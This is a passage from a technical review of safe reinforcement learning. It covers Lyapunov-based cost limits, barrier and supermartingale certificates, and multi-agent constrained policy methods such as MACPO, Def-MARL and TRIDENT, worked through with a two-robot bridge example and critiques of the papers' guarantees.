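Any other policy stays within the cost limit d₀ if it satisfies the same inequality at every state, with PL computed under that policy. Its expected cost at each step is then at most the expected drop in L. When these bounds are summed over the run, the intermediate values of L cancel, so the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), which is at most d₀. The limit on the whole run can therefore be enforced with one inequality per state, each linear in the action probabilities at that state. L admits the policies that satisfy all of these inequalities.

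The most obvious choice for L is the baseline's expected cost. The inequality then holds with equality for the baseline, so a new policy may not move to states with a higher expected cost, even if the baseline uses only a small part of the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(s) ≥ 0 to d(s) and let L be the baseline's expected total of both. This gives the baseline a slack of ε(s) in the inequality at s, which a new policy can use. If ε is the same at every state, the largest value that keeps L(s₀) within the limit is the unused part of the limit divided by the baseline's expected run length.

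For example, suppose the baseline cost is 0.02, the limit is 0.05 and the expected run is 30 steps. The slack is then (0.05 − 0.02)/30 = 0.001 per step. Robot 1 learns while robot 2's policy stays fixed. At the entrance, the baseline always waits for a second flash of the signal. Entering at once would raise the expected future cost by 0.004. If the new policy does not change the length of the run, it may enter at once with probability at most 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.004 = 0.001.

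If entering at once also shortens the run by three steps on average, the shorter run lowers L by 0.003, because L includes 0.001 for every remaining step. The net increase is then 0.001, and the robot may always enter at once. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) point out in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* that this time term pushes the agent towards policies that finish in fewer actions. The term also prevents a slow policy from gaining extra slack by prolonging the run, since every additional step uses up some of L.

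The slack ε can vary between states. Chow and colleagues also solve for the ε with the largest sum over all states, which puts the entire unused budget on the state that the baseline visits least. If the unused budget is 0.03 and the baseline visits that state 0.01 times per run on average, the slack there is 0.03/0.01 = 3, and it is zero in every other state. The paper's learning algorithms use a constant slack.

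A policy that meets the limit may still be suboptimal, since L may exclude the best policy. The 2018 paper proves that a suitable L admits an optimal policy if the baseline is already close enough to one, but the two must be extremely close. In the example, with a maximum run length of 100 steps and a constraint cost of at most 1 per step, the total variation distance between their action probabilities could be at most 0.03/(2 × 100²), or 0.0000015, at any state. Checking this would also require a good estimate of the baseline's distance from an unknown optimal policy. In practice, the theorem is mostly a reason to recompute L as the policy improves.

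### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats two steps. It first computes L, including the slack, for the current policy. It then computes that policy's expected ordinary cost and, at each state, picks the action probabilities that lower this cost most while satisfying the constraint set by L. The new policy becomes the baseline for the next round.

Every policy in the sequence meets the limit if the starting policy does. The ordinary cost never goes up, because the current policy is always among the admitted ones. The slack usually shrinks. If the first update brings the robot's constraint cost to 0.044 and the expected run to 25 steps, the next slack is 0.006/25 = 0.00024 per step. The sequence converges if the two optimisation steps include extra terms that make their solutions unique, but it may converge to a suboptimal policy.

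Safe value iteration updates the estimated costs one step at a time, taking the minimum over admitted policies, rather than fully evaluating each policy before improving it. Its policies also meet the limit at every iteration, but the paper does not prove that they improve steadily.

When the model is unknown, neural networks replace the exact calculations. One network estimates the expected constraint cost and another estimates the expected remaining time, and the algorithm computes L from these estimates. It then solves the small linear program for a batch of sampled states and trains the policy network to match the solutions. Chow and colleagues built one such algorithm on deep Q-learning and another on approximate policy iteration.

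### The 2018 experiments

The test was a 25 × 25 grid in which a robot had to reach a goal. Each move had a penalty of 1, reaching the goal had a reward of 1,000, and each step on an obstacle had a constraint cost of 1. In the standard setting, obstacles covered 30% of the terrain, and a move went in a random direction with probability 0.05. The constraint allowed an average of at most five steps on obstacles in an episode of up to 200 steps, so a policy that counted as safe could still hit obstacles regularly.

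With a known model and obstacle densities from 0 to 0.5, safe policy iteration always met the limit and performed well. Safe value iteration also met it, but numerical instability reduced its performance at high densities. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to break the limit as the density grew. Older conservative methods stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. One of them divides the limit of 5 evenly over the maximum of 200 steps, which allows an expected obstacle cost of only 0.025 at each step, even if the robot has used little of the limit so far.

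On a 60 × 60 grid, each iteration took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed about 60 iterations, or roughly 25 minutes, and safe value iteration needed about 200, or roughly 83 minutes. The exact linear program took more than 9,500 seconds, about 2 hours and 40 minutes, but it returned the true optimum.

The learning experiments used limits of 1 and 5 and gave the agent either its position or an image of the map. They started from a randomised policy rather than a safe one, so the theorem did not apply at the start. Chow and colleagues report that once their algorithms had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and broke the limit more, even though the experimenters had tuned λ by grid search. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one small family of grid worlds and don't establish that neural networks preserve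 the guarantee.

### Continuous actions

A robot that chooses a speed has infinitely many actions, and its real-valued position gives infinitely many states, each with its own inequality. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) presents two ways to handle this. Both use discounted costs, for which the constant slack is (1 − γ) times the unused budget. With γ = 0.99 and the unused budget of 0.03 from above, the slack is 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003.

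Parameter projection adjusts the weights of the policy network so that the update satisfies a linear approximation of the Lyapunov inequalities. It enforces only their average over sampled states, so slack at some states can offset a large violation at another. The resulting method is nearly the same as constrained policy optimization without its line search.

Action projection adds a final layer to the policy network that checks every action and changes it as little as possible. Suppose the baseline drives at 1.0 m/s, the network proposes 1.5 m/s, and L rises by 0.002 for each extra metre per second. A slack of 0.0003 permits an increase of 0.15 m/s, so the layer outputs 1.15 m/s. In general, the layer subtracts a multiple of the gradient of L from the proposed action. The published formula has a plus sign, which would push the action further past the limit. The layer relies on a linear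 approximation, so it can let through an unsafe action if the risk rises steeply with speed.

In simulated tasks such as a running robot with a speed limit and a robot that collects objects while avoiding bombs, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit, while under the Lagrangian method the cost hovered around it. Action projection often learned faster and violated the limit less than parameter projection. In an indoor navigation task that limited the total impact energy of collisions, every method, including both Lyapunov ones, ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and randomness, and add that the limit may have been too strict. They then ran one of the policies on a real Fetch robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided the furniture and the people walking about. The trial shows that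 the policy could work outside the simulator, but 500 metres is too short to show that it rarely fails.

### Charging for the first violation

The constraint cost can be chosen so that its expected total equals the probability of violating a safety specification. The 2018 paper does this for a forbidden region by adding a flag to the state, so that only the first visit adds to the total. A monitor extends this method to any safety specification.

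The bridge monitor's "bad" state lasts forever, so a cost of 1 in that state would recur at every step. If a policy breaks a rule in 1% of runs and those runs continue for 20 steps in "bad", its expected cost would be 0.2 instead of 0.01. To count each violation once, the monitor needs "bad" split into "just broken", which lasts one step, and "broken earlier". The monitor now has four states, and the two-robot product has 200. With a cost of 1 in "just broken" and 0 elsewhere, a run's total cost is 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The expected cost therefore equals the probability of a violation, and a limit of 0.05 allows at most 5% of runs to break a rule.

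The Lyapunov function then becomes a barrier certificate of the kind defined earlier. Before a violation the cost is zero, so the inequality reduces to PL(s) ≤ L(s), and in the state "just broken" L must be at least 1. L therefore certifies both the policy it came from and the updated one. But over 1,000 training episodes, a limit of 0.05 permits about 50 violations. If the limit is 0 and the baseline never breaks a rule, L allows only actions that are certain to lead to states from which the baseline is still safe.

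All of this requires summing costs without discounting, because a limit on discounted cost can allow a policy that is certain to break a rule late in the run. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts only about 0.05 times as much as one at the start. Discounting is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, so at this γ the constraint covers a run of random length that averages 100 steps.

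A stricter limit can compensate over a fixed time span. A violation within the first H steps adds at least γ^H to the discounted total, so the probability of such a violation is at most d₀/γ^H. To keep this probability below 5% over 300 steps, the discounted limit must be about 0.0025 with γ = 0.99, or 0.037 with γ = 0.999. For infinite runs, no positive discounted limit gives a useful bound, because the violation can always come later.

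### Certificates from value functions

Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate a value function V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, this function contains a certificate for temporal-logic rules that hold with probability one. Take a Streett pair (R, S), which requires the run to visit S infinitely often if it visits R infinitely often. Let U contain the states in S and those from which the policy will never visit R or S again. The reward is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere. Then W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s) is a Streett supermartingale if three assumptions hold:

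- the run starts in a set I and never leaves it;
- from every state in I, the run reaches U with probability one;
- from the states of I that are in R but outside S, the average time to reach U is at most some number H.

Outside U there is no reward, so V(s) equals γ times the average next value. The average next value is therefore larger than V(s), so on average V rises and W falls as the run approaches a reward. Because of the bound H, the average drop in W is at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1).

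For example, let R be the entrance and S the bridge. Robot 1 moves onto the bridge with probability 0.25 per step, stays for one step and then returns to the entrance. With γ = 0.9, V is 1.84 at the entrance and 2.65 on the bridge, so W is 8.16 and 7.35 respectively. From the entrance, the average next value of W is 0.25 × 7.35 + 0.75 × 8.16 = 7.96, a drop of 0.20. The Streett conditions allow W to rise on the bridge.

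A practical drawback of this reward is that defining U requires knowing which states the policy can never leave for R or S. This knowledge is not needed for rules of the form "visit S infinitely often", where R contains every state and U is just S. For other rules, a second reward gives a positive value for visits to S and a penalty for visits to R outside S, and discounts only at those steps. It requires the average number of steps in R before reaching S to be at most H from anywhere in I. The positive value must also be at least about 5.2 times the penalty for H = 4 and γ = 0.99.

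Neither reward helps with the two bridge rules. For a safety specification, R is the "bad" state and S is empty, so the assumptions already force I to exclude "bad". A set that contains the start, excludes "bad" and that the system can never leave is itself a proof of safety, and W is constant on it. The theorems also don't cover robots that occasionally misread the signal. For those robots, the undiscounted first-violation cost is the more useful value function.

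Abate and colleagues tested the theorems on a 20 × 20 grid where a move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight temporal-logic rules, they took one policy that satisfied the rule with probability 1 and another that did not, and computed the value functions exactly. The certificates passed for all the satisfying policies and failed for all the others. PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities directly, confirmed that the failing policies satisfied their rules with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83. The tests had only one agent. They also used exact value functions, so they confirm the theory but don't show how it works with a learned critic.

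If a formal check covers every state in I, an inaccurate critic cannot lead to a false proof, because the check depends only on whether W satisfies the inequalities. However, the critic's errors can easily make the check fail. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the theorem guarantees an average drop of only about 0.0037, so errors of 0.002 in the learned values can break the inequality.

### Where the training guarantee breaks

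The method of Chow and colleagues needs a baseline policy that is already safe. Jeddi and colleagues object that in many realistic tasks no such policy is known beforehand. The policy with the lowest possible constraint cost could serve as the baseline, but the agent would have to learn it first and may break rules while doing so. If the baseline's constraint cost is 0.20 and the limit is 0.05, the formula gives a slack of −0.005 per step, which the baseline itself cannot satisfy.

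Even with a safe baseline, the slack is calculated from estimates, so it can be wrong. If the true violation probability is 0.02, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a margin of error of about 0.009, and the slack in the example could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.0013. Errors in L matter more because they add up over the run, in the same way that drift weakens a barrier certificate. If the true inequality fails by 0.001 at each step, the bound on the total cost grows by 0.001 times the new policy's expected run length. With an expected length of 30 steps, the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

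These errors are likely to be largest where the new policy departs from the baseline, because there is little data there. Jeddi and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and they use an ensemble of networks to estimate the chance of a violation and choose cautious actions. This may reduce violations, but estimating uncertainty does not bound the error. Kushwaha and Biron identify the open problem for Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning as whether certificates remain valid under function approximation and changing data.

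The proof also assumes that only one policy changes. If robot 2 updates its policy while robot 1 is learning, the transition probabilities used to compute L change as well, and two updates that are each safe alone may together exceed the limit.

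## Cost limits when several agents learn at once

Suppose both robots reach the bridge together after the flash, and each drives on immediately with probability 0.1. They meet on the bridge with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.05. As long as robot 2 keeps its policy, robot 1 can save time by raising its own probability to 0.5, which brings the risk exactly to the limit. Robot 2 can likewise go to 0.5 if robot 1 keeps its policy. If both make this change at the same time, they meet with probability 0.25, five times the limit.

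Each update alone adds 0.04 to the risk, but the two together add 0.24. The other 0.16 is the product of the two increases, 0.4 × 0.4, and neither robot's calculation includes it. This product is much smaller when the steps are small. If each robot raises its probability by 0.01, each update alone adds 0.001 and the product adds 0.0001. The robots still have to share the unused budget, because two updates that each use all of it exceed the limit even without the product.

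The robots' learned estimates also go out of date. If robot 1 trains a cost critic while robot 2 enters with probability 0.1, the critic estimates the risk of entering at 0.1. After robot 2's update the true risk is 0.5, so the critic is wrong even if it was exact before. This is the non-stationarity of multi-agent learning. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

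### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest remedy is to subtract the same penalty from every agent's reward. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, tried this on three simulated agents that had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. With a low penalty weight, the agents left one of the three behind to reduce the risk. With a weight 25 times higher, they avoided violations but no longer went to the goals.

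A shared penalty also gives no information about which agent should change. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying one payload past an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty when the payload hits the obstacle, their corrections conflict and the team can get stuck.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of two algorithms that Gu and colleagues propose, adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. After each round, it adds η(J − d) to λ, where J is the measured cost, d is the limit and η is a learning rate, while keeping λ at or above zero. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the algorithm as easy to implement and usually faster than its trust-region counterpart, but unable to guarantee that hard constraints are met.

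The method works worst when the limit is zero. The cost is never negative, so J − d is never negative, and λ can only rise. Zhang and colleagues note that the gradients grow with λ, which makes training unstable. They found that the official implementation uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ for λ. At that rate, even an excess of 10 in each of 10,000 updates raises λ by 0.01, so the algorithm behaves much like a fixed penalty. When they raised the rate to 0.003, the algorithm performed worst of all the methods in their three-agent particle simulations.

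These algorithms train the agents centrally. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a version for agents that know only their own rewards and constraints and communicate with their neighbours over a network. The paper gives a convergence rate, but Gu and colleagues object that requiring consensus makes neighbours share policy parameters, which can lead to worse solutions.

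*SafeDiSTL* combines a multiplier with signal temporal logic. Its rules require every margin in a given set to stay non-negative throughout a run, and the cost of the run is the size of its worst violation. Suppose the robots must stay at least 2 metres apart and their distances at four successive steps are 1.9, 1.8, 1.85 and 1.7 metres. The violations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.3. At each step, the algorithm adds only the increase in the largest violation so far, so the step costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the worst violation, 0.3.

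It then divides each charge among the agents according to how strongly their actions at that step affect the run's robustness, which it calculates by differentiating through the simulator. If robot 1's influence is three times robot 2's, a charge of 0.1 becomes 0.15 for robot 1 and 0.05 for robot 2, and the average is still 0.1. The shares depend on the size of the influence but not its direction, so a robot that steers hard away from the other can receive as large a share as one that steers towards it.

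Zheng and colleagues report 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as constrained baselines in payload transport, and 50–68% more throughput in a traffic task. *SafeDiSTL* combines temporal logic with multi-agent reinforcement learning but provides no certificate, and its multiplier limits only the average size of the worst violation.

### Small steps, one agent at a time

The second algorithm of Gu and colleagues, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), updates the agents one after another and restricts how far each policy may move. It measures the distance between the old and the new policy by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows roughly with the square of a small change in the action probabilities. For each agent i, it uses data from the old joint policy to calculate a surrogate S_i, which predicts how agent i's own change will affect its cost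 J_i. The safety argument rests on the bound

J_i(new) ≤ J_i(old) + S_i + ν · (sum of all agents' KL divergences),

where each divergence is the largest at any state, ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)², and A is the most that a single action of agent i can change its expected cost. S_i does not depend on the other agents' new policies, so each agent can check its own limit and leave the other agents' changes to the last term. The theorem concludes that the team's reward never falls and that every limit holds after every update. It also covers the first policy in the sequence, so training has to start from a safe one.

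As stated, however, the last term is too small to cover the other agents' changes. If robot 2 enters slightly more often, robot 1's cost rises in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence rises only with the square of the change. Suppose γ = 0.5 and there is a cost of 1 when the robots meet, one step after both enter. Robot 1 still enters with probability 0.1, while robot 2's probability of entering rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Robot 1's expected cost then rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but the bound allows a rise of at most 0.00019. Such errors can add up over many small updates. One can repair the bound by replacing S_i with a prediction of the combined effect of all agents' changes and taking A over joint actions.

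The repaired bound would permit only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and an unused budget of 0.04, each of two robots could raise its probability from 0.1 to about 0.1003 in one update, even if the surrogate predicted no increase in cost. With ten robots, each could raise it to about 0.1001. Gu and colleagues also note that evaluating the divergence at every state can be intractable. The practical algorithm therefore relies on approximations, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

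### A budget for the task instead of a weight on safety

Def-MARL, which Zhang and colleagues propose, is designed to prevent all violations rather than keep their average low. Each agent has a function h_i that is positive when the agent is unsafe, and the team's h is the largest of these. The method uses the epigraph form of the problem, which sets a limit z on the task cost, such as the time taken. For each z, the method trains a joint policy to minimise the larger of the worst future value of h and the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. When the agents run the policy, they look for the smallest z at which both quantities are at most zero.

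Suppose one joint policy gets both robots across in 10 steps with a worst h of 0.5, and another takes 14 steps with a worst h of −0.2. At z = 12, the larger of the worst h and the step count minus z is 0.5 for the fast policy and 2 for the slow one, so neither is acceptable. At z = 14, these values are 0.5 and 0, so the team uses the slow policy. The budget z is subtracted from the cost, whereas λ multiplies it, so a large z does not produce large gradients.

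Agents can search for z separately. Each one learns the worst future value of its own h_i, finds the smallest z that keeps this value at or below zero, and sends that z to the others. The team then uses the largest of these values. In most of the experiments, the agents skipped this exchange and each used their own z, which made little difference.

When values are exact and motion is deterministic, the worst future value of h is itself a barrier function. It never rises along a run, and it is positive wherever a violation lies ahead. The learned version contains errors, so Zhang and colleagues require a safety margin. In one three-agent task, 93.4% of agents stayed safe with no margin and 100% with the largest margin.

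The experiments used three random seeds and 32 starting positions per task. Without the exchange of z values, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe across six tasks with three agents each. When a policy trained with 8 agents was tested with 512, 99.5% of them stayed safe, so two or three agents per run broke a constraint on average. The largest team that could be trained had 16 agents, because centralised training ran out of GPU memory.

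In a hardware test, three small drones passed through a corridor and covered their goals from all 16 starting positions. A decentralised planner that optimises a few steps ahead succeeded in 62.5% of its trials. If the 16 starts were independent draws, the drones' true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, extend the approach to agents that act at irregular intervals. Def-MARL trains on random values of z, which they argue adds noise, and it has to search for z again at every step of a run. Their method computes the best z during training from the current value estimates and trains a policy that does not depend on z. If the estimates predict a violation, no z satisfies the condition, so the method treats the best z as infinite and clips it to the top of the allowed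 range, which makes training concentrate on safety.

In simulated particle and walking-robot tasks, their method had nearly the lowest cost and the fewest violations in every scenario, compared with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier epigraph method. Setting z too low led to many more violations. Neither epigraph method uses temporal logic, although a monitor could add it.

### Lyapunov constraints for a team

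The single-agent inequality of Chow and colleagues extends to a team whose members update in turn, if the model is exact. Let L be a Lyapunov function for the baseline joint policy, defined on the state of the whole team. Robot 1 picks a new policy that satisfies the inequality while robot 2 keeps its old one. Robot 2 then does the same against robot 1's new policy, with the same L. Robot 2 can always satisfy the inequality by keeping its old policy. After the last update, the joint policy satisfies the inequality at every state, so its expected cost is within the limit.

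In the example, if robot 1 goes to 0.5, robot 2 has to stay at 0.1. If robot 1 stops at 0.3, robot 2 may go to about 0.167, since 0.3 × 0.167 ≈ 0.05. So the order of the updates affects how the agents share the budget. The argument also depends on robot 2 responding to the state of the whole team. If it cannot see whether robot 1 is at the entrance, robot 2's action probabilities have to satisfy the inequality in both cases.

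Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, combine sequential updates with a learned Lyapunov function. Their method is for teams whose actions mix discrete choices, such as which server a drone should use, with continuous ones, such as its speed. One component corrects the gradients for the discrete choices, and another builds known physics into the reward critic. The safety component uses a cost critic V_c(s), which estimates the expected discounted cost from state s. It sets L(s) = V_c(s) + ξ, where ξ is a small non-negative constant, and requires the new joint policy to satisfy

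PL(s) − L(s) ≤ −α(L(s) − d)

at every state, where PL(s) is the average of L one step later, d is the limit and α is between 0 and 1.

In terms of the remaining margin h = d − L, this becomes Ph(s) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), which is the discrete barrier condition with the opposite sign and an average over next states. With α = 0.1, as in the experiments, and d = 0.05, if a state has L = 0.15, the average L over next states must be at most 0.14. If a state has L = 0.02, the average may rise to 0.023. Meng and colleagues call the condition non-expansion when L is below the limit, but L may keep rising towards the limit, though on average not past it.

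A more serious problem is that the inequality leaves out the cost of the current step. Suppose that a meeting on the bridge costs 1 and the robots then back off and carry on. Under the baseline they never meet, so with ξ = 0, L is 0 in normal operation and 1 during a meeting. A new policy that causes a meeting with probability 0.005 per step gives PL = 0.005, exactly the amount the inequality permits (αd = 0.1 × 0.05). But with γ = 0.99, the new policy's expected discounted cost is about 0.49, nearly ten times the limit. The inequality of Chow and colleagues rules this out because it subtracts the cost of each step from L.

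### How TRIDENT updates the agents

The constraint that the algorithm actually optimises does account for the cost of every step. The agents update in a fixed order, each against the new policies of those before it and the old policies of the rest. Each agent improves the expected reward under two constraints:

- the average cost advantage, meaning how much the new actions raise the expected cost compared with the old policy, is at most (1 − γ)(d − V_c);
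- the average KL divergence from its old policy is at most a number δ.

Meng and colleagues call the first constraint a linearisation of the Lyapunov inequality, but α no longer appears in it, and it limits an average instead of every state. With γ = 0.99 and an unused budget of 0.03, the average may be at most 0.0003, the same as the slack per state in the 2019 method of Chow and colleagues. But here a rise of 0.03 at one state passes if that state makes up only 1% of the data and nothing changes elsewhere. The constraint is close to the one in other trust-region methods such as MACPO.

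If the estimated cost is above the limit, the agent skips this optimisation and takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and follows the gradient that lowers the violated costs. Meng and colleagues say that MACPO instead repeats the previous policy when no update is feasible. An appendix to *SafeDiSTL* describes a recovery step in MACPO as well, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest. The recovery step starts only once the estimate exceeds the limit, by which time the agents may already have run an unsafe policy.

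The main safety theorem bounds the total violation during training. The violation at each update is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, and the sum over K updates grows no faster than √K. The average violation per update therefore tends to zero, but the total may keep growing. If the bound is 1 after 100 updates, it is 10 after 10,000. The theorem allows unsafe policies throughout training, and it bounds only violations in expected cost, which is an average over many runs.

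The proof also has gaps. It relies on the Lyapunov inequality for the claim that a recovery step shrinks the excess by a factor of 1 − α from one training update to the next. But that inequality compares successive states within one run, and the recovery step does not enforce it. The proof also requires δ to shrink as K grows. The safety part sets δ proportional to 1/√K and the reward part sets it proportional to 1/K, while the experiments fix it at 0.01. With a fixed δ, the sum in the proof grows in proportion to K, which is the rate the method is supposed to avoid.

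### Results for up to 32 drones

TRIDENT's headline results come from a simulation in which four drones relay computing tasks for 20 people on the ground. Each drone has an energy budget, and the team has to maintain a minimum coverage. Over ten seeds and 20,000 episodes, the energy constraint failed 0.8% of the time and the coverage constraint 0.6%. Meng and colleagues add these two rates to get a total of 1.4, compared with 31.0 for MADDPG, a widely used multi-agent algorithm without safety constraints, and 5.9 for MACPO. The reported reductions of 95.5% and 76.3% are based on these totals. The total can exceed 100, as it does for a random policy (110.4), so it is not the share of episodes with a violation.

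According to the abstract, TRIDENT also earned 13.5% more reward than the strongest unconstrained baseline. That figure matches the comparison with MADDPG (−4.68 for TRIDENT against −5.41). But FACMAC was the strongest unconstrained baseline in the same results, at −5.07, and TRIDENT's improvement over it is about 7.7%.

With more drones, the violation totals were as follows, over five seeds:

| Method | 4 drones | 8 drones | 16 drones | 32 drones |
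|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 31 | 74 | 186 | 453 |
| MACPO | 5.9 | 11.4 | 24.7 | 58.3 |
| TRIDENT | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 12.4 |

TRIDENT still has 79% fewer violations than MACPO at 32 drones, but its total violations grow roughly in proportion to the number of drones. The team as a whole therefore becomes less safe as it grows, even though violations per drone stay about the same.

In tests with four drones that removed one component at a time, the total rose from 1.4 to 8.3 when a Lagrange multiplier replaced the Lyapunov component, to 7.5 without the trust region, to 3.9 without the recovery step and to 3.7 when the agents no longer updated in sequence. These results give some support for using constrained, sequential updates rather than a multiplier. They do not test the Lyapunov inequality itself, because the optimisation uses the averaged constraint instead.

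In a second simulation, eight vehicles crossed a four-way intersection. TRIDENT had no collisions during training, compared with 2.1 for MACPO. A shielded learner, which blocks unsafe actions, also had none but earned less reward. This result is the closest to the bridge, but the guarantee still applies to an expected discounted cost, not to a temporal-logic rule.

### Stability without safety

Some Lyapunov methods for several learning controllers guarantee stability instead of a cost limit. Yao, Han and Yin (2024), in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, divide a chemical plant with two reactors and a separator into subsystems, each with its own controller. The cost of a subsystem is the squared distance between its state and a target state. Each subsystem also has a Lyapunov function L_i, which depends on its own state and must lie between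 two fixed positive multiples of this cost. The expected total cost converges to zero if the sum of the L_i falls on average by at least a constant times the total cost and the plant settles into a unique long-run distribution of states.

This division requires little communication, since the controllers exchange single numbers during training and nothing afterwards. One L_i may rise for a while as long as the others fall by more. But the condition is hard to meet in a noisy plant. Yao and colleagues average over the long-run distribution, where the expected value of the sum is the same before and after a step. The average fall is then zero, so the condition can hold only if the long-run cost is also zero, which is impossible when noise keeps pushing the plant away from its target.

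Convergence does not prevent a violation on the way to the target, as with the single robot that overshot the stop line. In this example, the bridge runs from −2 to 2 metres. Robot 1 starts at −10 with its target at 10, and robot 2 starts at 10 with its target at −10. Each halves its distance to its target at every step, so after one step both are at 0, in the middle of the bridge. That step reduces the sum of their squared distances to their targets from 800 to 200. Each robot's function depends only on that robot's position, so neither accounts for the other robot.

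## Local certificates that together cover the whole team

A single function of the joint state would cover every agent, but it soon becomes too large to find as the team grows. Instead, each agent can have a function of its own state, and its neighbours (the agents that affect its motion) may raise the value of that function by a limited amount. If these limits are small enough, the sum or maximum of the local functions is a certificate for the whole team.

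### The small-gain condition

Suppose that several delivery robots drive in formation and each adjusts its speed to the robots near it. V_i measures how far robot i is from its intended position, and at every step

V_i(next) ≤ 0.8 × V_i + 0.1 × (sum of its neighbours' values).

Alone, a robot would lose at least 20% of its V per step. Each neighbour can add up to 10% of that neighbour's V. If m is the largest V in the team and every robot has k neighbours, every robot's next V is at most (0.8 + 0.1k) × m.

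| Neighbours per robot | Bound on the next m | Bound on m after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × m | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.0 × m | 1 |
| 3 | 1.1 × m | 2.59 |

If each robot has one neighbour, the robots converge on their positions. If each has two, m cannot rise, but it need not fall. For example, if the robots form a ring and every V is 1, the inequalities allow every V to stay at 1 forever. If each has three, the inequalities allow m to grow by 10% per step. The robots may still converge in these last two cases, because the inequalities are only upper bounds, but these functions no longer prove that they will.

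The small-gain condition requires each agent's gains, here 0.8 plus 0.1 per neighbour, to add up to less than 1. This limits how many neighbours each agent can have, whatever the size of the team. A thousand robots with one neighbour each satisfy the condition, but four robots that all affect one another do not, because each has three neighbours and its gains add up to 1.1. If every robot affects every other, the gain per neighbour would have to be below 0.022 for ten robots and about 0.002 for a hundred.

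Safety requires a slightly weaker condition than convergence. If every robot starts with V_i ≤ 1 and has V_i > 1 in all its forbidden states, the team stays safe as long as m never rises, so a total of exactly 1.0 is acceptable.

A sum counts the same influences by how many agents each agent affects, rather than by how many affect it. If a leader affects five followers and nobody affects the leader, the largest V falls by 10% per step, but the leader's contribution to the plain sum is multiplied by 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.3. Counting the leader's function five times solves this, because its contribution then falls from 5 times its current value to at most 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 times that value.

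Rescaling also helps in a line of three robots, where only the middle one has two neighbours. Dividing the middle robot's function by √2 brings all three totals to 0.94. In longer lines the best achievable total approaches 1, with 0.992 for ten robots and 0.9999 for a hundred. The proof still guarantees convergence, but the guaranteed rate is very slow.

### Influences that cancel

The small-gain condition treats every influence as harmful, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose that the robots form a ring and robot i's position error e_i changes according to

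e_i(next) = 0.8e_i + w_i, with w_i = 0.15(e_{i−1} − e_{i+1}).

With V_i = |e_i|, the gains sum to 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1, so the condition fails. With V_i = e_i², the change in V_i is −0.36e_i² + 1.6e_i w_i + w_i². The 1.6e_i w_i terms sum to zero around the ring, and the w_i² terms sum to at most 0.09 times the sum of the e_i². The sum of all V_i therefore falls by at least 27% per step, in a ring of any size.

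Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems*, use quadratic bounds of this form for networks with random disturbances. Each subsystem has a non-negative local function B_i that meets three conditions:

- B_i is at most η_i at the subsystem's starting states;
- B_i is at least 1 in its forbidden region;
- in every state, some control action keeps the expected change in B_i below a quadratic expression in the neighbours' influence and the subsystem's own output, whatever the neighbours do.

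If the quadratic expressions add up to at most zero for the actual connections, the sum of the B_i never rises on average and is a barrier certificate for the network. This holds even if the same disturbance affects several subsystems, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

Anand and colleagues alternate between local and central calculations. Each local calculation produces a candidate quadratic expression and value η_i for one subsystem. A central calculation then finds the nearest values that satisfy the condition for the whole network, and these become the targets for the next round of local calculations. If a designer found all the local functions first and then checked whether they fit together, a failed check would mean starting again.

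Dense coupling makes both calculations require more computation. The time for the central step generally grows with the cube of the number of subsystems, although it can grow linearly for some sparse networks. Each additional neighbour adds an input to the local search.

### Breaking a temporal-logic rule into tasks

The same paper handles omega-regular rules, written as Streett pairs (R, S). Its method ignores S and tries to prove that the run visits R only finitely often, which is enough to satisfy the pair.

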